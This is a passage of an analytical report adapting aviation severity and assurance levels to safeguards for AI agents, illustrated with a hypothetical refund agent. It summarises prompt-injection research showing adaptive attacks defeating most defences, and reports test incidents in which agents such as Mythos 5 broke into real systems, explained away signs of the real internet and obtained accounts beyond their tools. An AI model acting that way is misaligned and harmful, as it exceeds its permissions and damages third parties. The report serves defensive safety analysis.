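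An analyst would probably have put these exercises in class 1 beforehand, because the company, its computers and its secrets were all invented and destroying them would hurt nobody. Anthropic conceded that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

The actual harm in the Opus 4.7 case, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the first three, looks like class 3, assuming each row of the database described one person. The class could have been higher with bad luck, since a popular piece of malicious software could reach far more than 15 systems.

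The most likely mistake would have been to count the test's isolation as part of the severity. Aviation assesses severity separately from protection. An analyst who did the same would have assumed that the isolation had failed and considered what an agent with orders to break into computers could then do. That harm is at least class 4, and the analyst could reach this rating without predicting that a fictional company would have a real company's name. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later acknowledged that the tests had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

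An analyst would also have been wrong to trust the models to stop. Anthropic at first thought that they had mostly believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had concluded that they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates in ordinary use may be lower, since the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models' better conduct makes the harm less likely but not less severe.

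The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in late July, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* nonetheless describes the test as "routine". The blogger Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's finding that agents took unsanctioned action in 19 instances across 122 attempts. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm. The incident's class would be low if based on what happened, but 4 or 5 if based on what the agents could reach. AISI could have worked out the higher class before the test from the agents' tools alone.

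The incidents also show that the record of accidents involving AI agents may have large gaps. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the fourth case, which the company found later while gathering transcripts for outside reviewers. Aviation's accident record is much more complete because people notice when an airliner crashes.

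### Can anyone list the effects in advance?

The case for listing an agent's possible harms is strong when the agent has narrow tools. The refund agent can't refund more than the shop has sold, however badly it behaves. The analyst also doesn't need to understand how the model works. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) similarly says that rating the impact of an attack on a car takes only a general understanding of how people use the system, while rating how easily the attack could succeed takes much more technical detail.

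The opposing view is that capable agents will find effects that nobody thought to list. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its software, and the account required an email address. It tried to get a phone number so that it could sign up for email, couldn't find the money to pay for one, and then found an email provider that didn't require a number. Nobody had given it an email account or the security company's credentials, so a list of its tools at the start would have left out much of what it could use by the end.

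Anthropic admitted that its testing before release "did not anticipate" these incidents, and described the range of conditions in which a model might misbehave as "vast". This is a serious problem for predicting when a model will misbehave, but less so for severity classes, which rank effects. A single entry such as "The agent runs malicious code on strangers' computers" covers every way the agent might do it.

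But the analyst also has to judge how large the effect could be, and with general tools there may be no obvious limit. An agent that can run any program and reach any website could do roughly what a skilled human hacker could, so the only cautious class for it is 5. If most of the powerful agents end up in class 5, the scale no longer helps a company decide which needs the most attention. The company could still use the scale to see what it would gain by restricting an agent's access.

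Several agents working together can do more severe harm than any of them could alone. Liu and colleagues give such a system the highest tier of any agent in it, which can therefore be too low. Suppose one agent can read the shop's customer records but send nothing, and another can send email but read no records. Neither could leak the records alone, but if they can exchange messages, together they can leak the details of all 2,000 customers, which is class 4. The analyst has to trace what passes between the agents, just as an aircraft analyst follows data from one system to the next.

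If the shop replaces the refund agent's model with a more capable one, the largest possible loss is still $300,000, although the chance of losing it may change. An agent with open internet access can break into better-defended systems when it runs on a more capable model, so its worst possible effect becomes more severe. A company that gives an agent such access therefore has to reconsider that agent's severity class every time it changes the model, even if the tools and job stay the same.

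## Could a severity class decide which safeguards an AI agent needs?

A company could use a severity class to decide how much evidence it needs before it relies on a safeguard. The class is less useful for deciding how strong a safeguard against prompt injection must be, because researchers have no stable way to measure that strength. For the most severe classes, the most dependable response is to limit what the agent can do.

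### Three ways to lower the risk

A company can lower the risk from an agent in three ways:

- It can reduce the worst effect, for example by removing the tool that sends email.
- It can make an attack harder, for example by training the model to ignore instructions hidden in messages.
- It can raise its confidence that a safeguard works, for example by paying outsiders to try to defeat it.

In aviation, the severity class determines how hard an attack must be and how much evidence the protection needs. It can't set a target for an attack's effect in the same way, because reducing the effect changes the class. If the kitchen shop's refund agent loses its permission to send email, the harm from opening a record it doesn't need falls from class 4 to class 1.

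The severity class assumes that nobody steps in, so an employee's approval should not lower it. The company should treat approval as a safeguard that needs its own evidence that it works, since an employee who approves 200 refunds a day may stop reading the requests.

Spending limits are a harder case. If the shop's payment company refuses to pay out more than $1,000, the agent can't lose more than that unless somebody sets the limit wrongly. The analyst could base the agent's class on the $1,000 loss, but require as much evidence that the limit works as the $300,000 loss it prevents would justify. Aviation treats the gateway filter in much the same way, basing its assurance level on the harm it stops rather than the inconvenience of losing the moving map.

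### How well do defences against prompt injection hold?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps changing the attack in response to the defence. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

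One defence, which trains the model to resist hidden instructions, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. For two others, which change how the prompt presents trusted and untrusted text, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. More than 500 people tried to defeat the defences in an online competition. Together they succeeded in all of a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

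These results are strong evidence against testing with a fixed list of attacks. They are less informative about how much work each defence creates for an attacker, which is what aviation's protection score estimates. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that was, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power.

A test that counts the attacker's attempts comes closer to aviation's measure. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out an errand with tools. The attacker controls part of one tool's reply and tries to make the agent do something harmless but unrelated. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario between them. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the target models resisted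 every attempt in the following shares of scenarios:

| Target model | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Even the best model, Argon, resisted in only 66% of the scenarios. Resistance also depended heavily on the attacker. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76% of scenarios when the weakest Gemini model attacked, but in only 34% when Argon did. When Argon could also carry lessons from one scenario to the next, the figure fell to 5%. Argon's own 66% comes from a test in which the attacker could not carry lessons over, so it may be too favourable.

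Other features of the test probably make the models look more vulnerable than they would be in use. Google DeepMind, where the team works, switched off the Gemini defences that operate outside the model. A model may also follow a harmless hidden instruction more readily than an order to steal something. A smaller test kept the outside defences on and used mostly malicious goals. The attackers succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, though they used a different attacking model and had only 25 attempts.

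The attackers in the main test also received a score after every attempt, whereas a stranger who emails the shop learns only whether a refund arrives. But the stranger may be able to buy access to the same model and practise on it first.

The documents that developers publish with new models can be more reassuring. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks reused from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That figure measures how often attacks written for other models succeed, and an attacker who wants the shop's money can write new ones.

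Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that resistance to hidden instructions is also just one part of an agent's safety. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. But without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in normal use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. An agent that ignores hidden instructions from a stranger might therefore still help a dishonest employee.

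### Several filters may fail together

A company could respond to these figures by adding more filters. Suppose it uses three, and each misses one attack in ten. If their failures were independent, one attack in a thousand would pass all three:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

But if every attack that passes one filter also passes the others, the rate stays at one in ten, the same as with a single filter.

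Nasr and colleagues' results were closer to the second case. Their attacks kept getting past the model and every detector they tested, even when several detectors were combined. Used alone, three of the four detectors let through over 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Three of the four were similar small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks, so they are likely to miss the same attacks. Many successful attacks also resembled ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would block a lot of genuine mail.

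The problem is similar to that of the gateway filter and signature check sharing a software library, but it is harder to investigate. Engineers can list the libraries two programs use, but not the mistakes two trained models have in common. Until they can, a company should count several model-based filters as one layer and choose a second layer that works differently, such as a spending limit.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend such filters as a limited part of a wider defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

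### Designs that limit the effect

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued for limiting the impact of attacks. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types text into a web page and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by telling the database which part of a request is data, but language models have no such boundary between data and instructions.

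David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and to assume that an attacker could get direct access to all the agent's tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

The article also recommends a rule from an online discussion involving the blogger Simon Willison. When a model processes material from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger can't issue refunds, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule restricts combinations of permissions, such as reading email and issuing refunds, that may each be acceptable alone.

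*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that lets an agent keep more of its usefulness. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. Another model reads the emails or documents but has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or an address. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against the company's rules before using a tool.

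An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the program, because the email never reaches the first model. But the design makes the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The gap would probably be larger for work in which the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do next.

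CaMeL also can't verify that an email is true. If a customer falsely claims that a mixer arrived broken, CaMeL will protect the steps of the refund process, but the agent may still pay a refund the customer isn't owed.

The logic of these designs is stronger than the evidence that they resist adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark from June, found that some defences protected agents from such attacks, especially those built into the system around the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), from the same month, was more cautious, reporting that it was unknown how well CaMeL and Progent, another system that checks an agent's actions against rules, would withstand a strong, optimised attack. Its proposed test also counts how often a defence asks a person for approval, since frequent requests are a nuisance and give the attacker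 more chances to fool someone.

The clearest result comes from a simpler task, keeping secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. By the same rule of thumb as for aircraft, this supports a leak rate below about one in 5,000, but only if future attacks resemble those in the test.

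The shop would find it harder to copy this success. A customer's address belongs in some replies and not in others, and code can check for that less easily than it can recognise a known password.

### What should each assurance level require?

No standard sets assurance levels for AI agents' safeguards. The levels below are illustrative and loosely follow aviation's SAL 1 to 3. Each level requires the evidence from the level before it, plus more.

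| Level | Evidence that the safeguard works |
|---|---|
| 1 | It is switched on, it stops known attacks, and somebody will notice if it stops working |
| 2 | Outsiders who know the design have attacked it adaptively, with a stated number of attempts |
| 3 | A code review shows that every route to the harm passes through it, whatever the model does |

Level 2 has to include the number of attempts, since Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell by 21 percentage points between 150 and 320 attempts. The company would also have to record which model attacked.

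A spending limit could reach level 3, because engineers can read the code and check that no payment bypasses it. A filter that relies on a model's judgement could not, because engineers can confirm that every message passes through the filter but can't review the trained network to find out which messages it will misjudge. More attack testing wouldn't be enough either, since a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

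Developers sometimes rely on the limited abilities of their models, which are not a safeguard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Some of its claims about safeguards are weaker. Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models had a severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment.

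Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for the research group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

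The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change while it checked their work. They published such criticism under those terms, so the veto is not much reason to doubt the criticism.

A model's limited ability shouldn't be given an assurance level, because the developer's next model may not have the same limits. Another part of the report already shows signs of this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

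Anthropic has also become less confident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to uncertainty after the break-ins during the company's hacking tests.

### Europe's proposal for machine learning in aviation

EASA already plans to require more evidence for machine learning systems whose failure would be more severe. An EASA concept paper gives guidance for Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person as a team. Each system gets an assurance level based on the harm its failure could do, so one that helps a crew land would need more evidence than one that sorts maintenance notes.

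EASA's plan for turning this guidance into rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on the concept paper. EASA published the first formal proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that this proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

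The first proposal left out cybersecurity. According to RTCA, EASA was considering in December 2025 how to adapt security work to machine learning, particularly the work on the data used to build a model. This could catch someone corrupting the training data, but it would not stop prompt injection, which happens once the model is in use. The proposal is therefore a useful precedent for grading evidence by severity, but it doesn't show how to grade protection against an attacker.

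### Safeguards for the refund agent

The scheme below applies the illustrative levels to the five classes of harm. Classes 3 and 4 use the pairs that the aviation committee discussed for major and hazardous effects.

| Class | Safeguards | Assurance levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, but the company records why it chose this class | None |
| 2 | One | 1 |
| 3 | Two that work in different ways | 2 and 1 |
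| 4 | Two that work in different ways, with the main one independent of any model's judgement | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | As for class 4, with an outside body agreeing that they are adequate | 3 and 2 |

The refund agent has three possible class 4 harms, depending on its permissions and on what the shop sells.

| Harm | Main safeguard | Second safeguard | Where the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refunds all 2,000 orders | Code pays only if the warehouse has scanned the returned goods | The payment company stops refunds at a fixed total | Broken goods that customers don't send back |
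| It emails customer records to strangers | Code gives it one customer's record at a time and sends replies only to the address on that order | A filter checks each reply for other people's details | Other ways for information to leave |
| It files away a report of contaminated medicine | An employee reads every email on the day it arrives | The agent puts urgent-looking messages first | Whether the employee really reads them all |

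If the shop applied the NCSC article's rule literally, it could not use the agent for refunds, because the agent has to read strangers' emails. The shop could instead divide the work, as CaMeL does. A model with no tools would read each email and return an order number and a reason, and ordinary code would decide whether to pay. An instruction hidden in an email could still cause a refund request for any order, but the code would pay only for goods the warehouse had received.

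The shop doesn't want broken mixers back, so there is no warehouse scan to check before refunding them. If the shop let the agent approve up to $1,000 of these refunds a day, an attack that nobody noticed for a month could cost $30,000, which is class 3. The $1,000 limit should therefore reset only after an employee has checked the earlier refunds. Each refund is $150, so the agent could approve only six between checks, and some shops might find it simpler to have an employee decide every case.

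For the email safeguards, the shop's engineers would have to search every tool that can carry text, because of routes like the calendar invitation in Owiredu-Ashley's tests. They would also have to check how customers change their addresses. If an attacker can put a new address on somebody else's order, the code will send that customer's details to the attacker.

The contaminated medicine is the most difficult case. Removing permissions doesn't help, because the harm comes from the agent failing to act. A program could look for words such as "contaminated", and a review could show that it checks every email, but customers may describe an illness in words that aren't on the list. The employee who reads everything is the best protection, but a code review can't check whether an employee pays attention, so this safeguard wouldn't meet level 3 as written. The shop should either not use the agent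 for this job or accept that it will save little time.

A $1,000 limit at each of the 500 shops that use the agent would reduce the largest loss from wrong refunds from $150 million to $500,000 and lower the class from 5 to 4. But if all the shops used the maker's own code for the limit, one mistake in that code could make the limit fail at every shop. It would be safer for the shops' payment companies to enforce the limits separately, as long as those companies don't use the same software.

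### The case for graded requirements, and the danger of false confidence

Graded requirements would make a company decide what evidence it needs before it sees the test results. Without them, a developer that wants to release a product can see a result such as 87% resistance and then decide that it is good enough. With graded requirements, companies could also see when restricting an agent would cost less than proving it safe without the restriction. The shop's managers might want its agent to send email, but change their minds when they see what it would cost to show, to level 3, that customer records can't leak.

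The scheme would also spare low-risk agents from expensive tests. An agent that suggests recipes from the shop's public catalogue needs little protection against attack, and companies would probably be more inclined to ignore a rule that treated it like a payment system.

The case against is that people will treat a level as a guarantee. The shop's managers may read "level 2" as "safe", although it means only that certain attackers with a certain number of attempts did not find a serious weakness. The number behind the level may also be imprecise. Kurakin and colleagues give two figures, 11% and 17%, for the resistance of Gemini 3.6 Flash to attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash, apparently with the same settings. Companies could also train their defences to withstand the particular attacks in a test, a practice that Nasr and colleagues warn against.

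A wrong class would cause even more trouble, because everything else depends on the class. If somebody had put Anthropic's hacking exercises in class 1 because the target company was fictional, the scheme would have required no safeguards.

These objections are strongest for safeguards that rely on a model. The evidence for a prompt-injection filter might be out of date within months, whereas an aircraft's signature check may remain sound for years. The attacking model, the number of attempts and the date should therefore be recorded with any level given to a model-based safeguard, and the level should expire when the agent's own model changes or a much stronger attacker becomes available.

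A company has no obvious way to know that a stronger attacker has arrived. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at other kinds of hacking may predict how well it attacks agents. But they compared only five models, and most of the pattern comes from Gemini 4 Argon, which was far ahead on both measures. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a hacking test, compared with 32% for Kimi K3, but was no better at attacking agents.

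A small shop couldn't afford a new adaptive test every few months, but the company that makes its agent could spread the cost over 500 customers. Both could reduce the need for such tests by using limits that don't depend on a model. For example, a more persuasive email won't raise the payment company's $1,000 limit if the agent can't change it.
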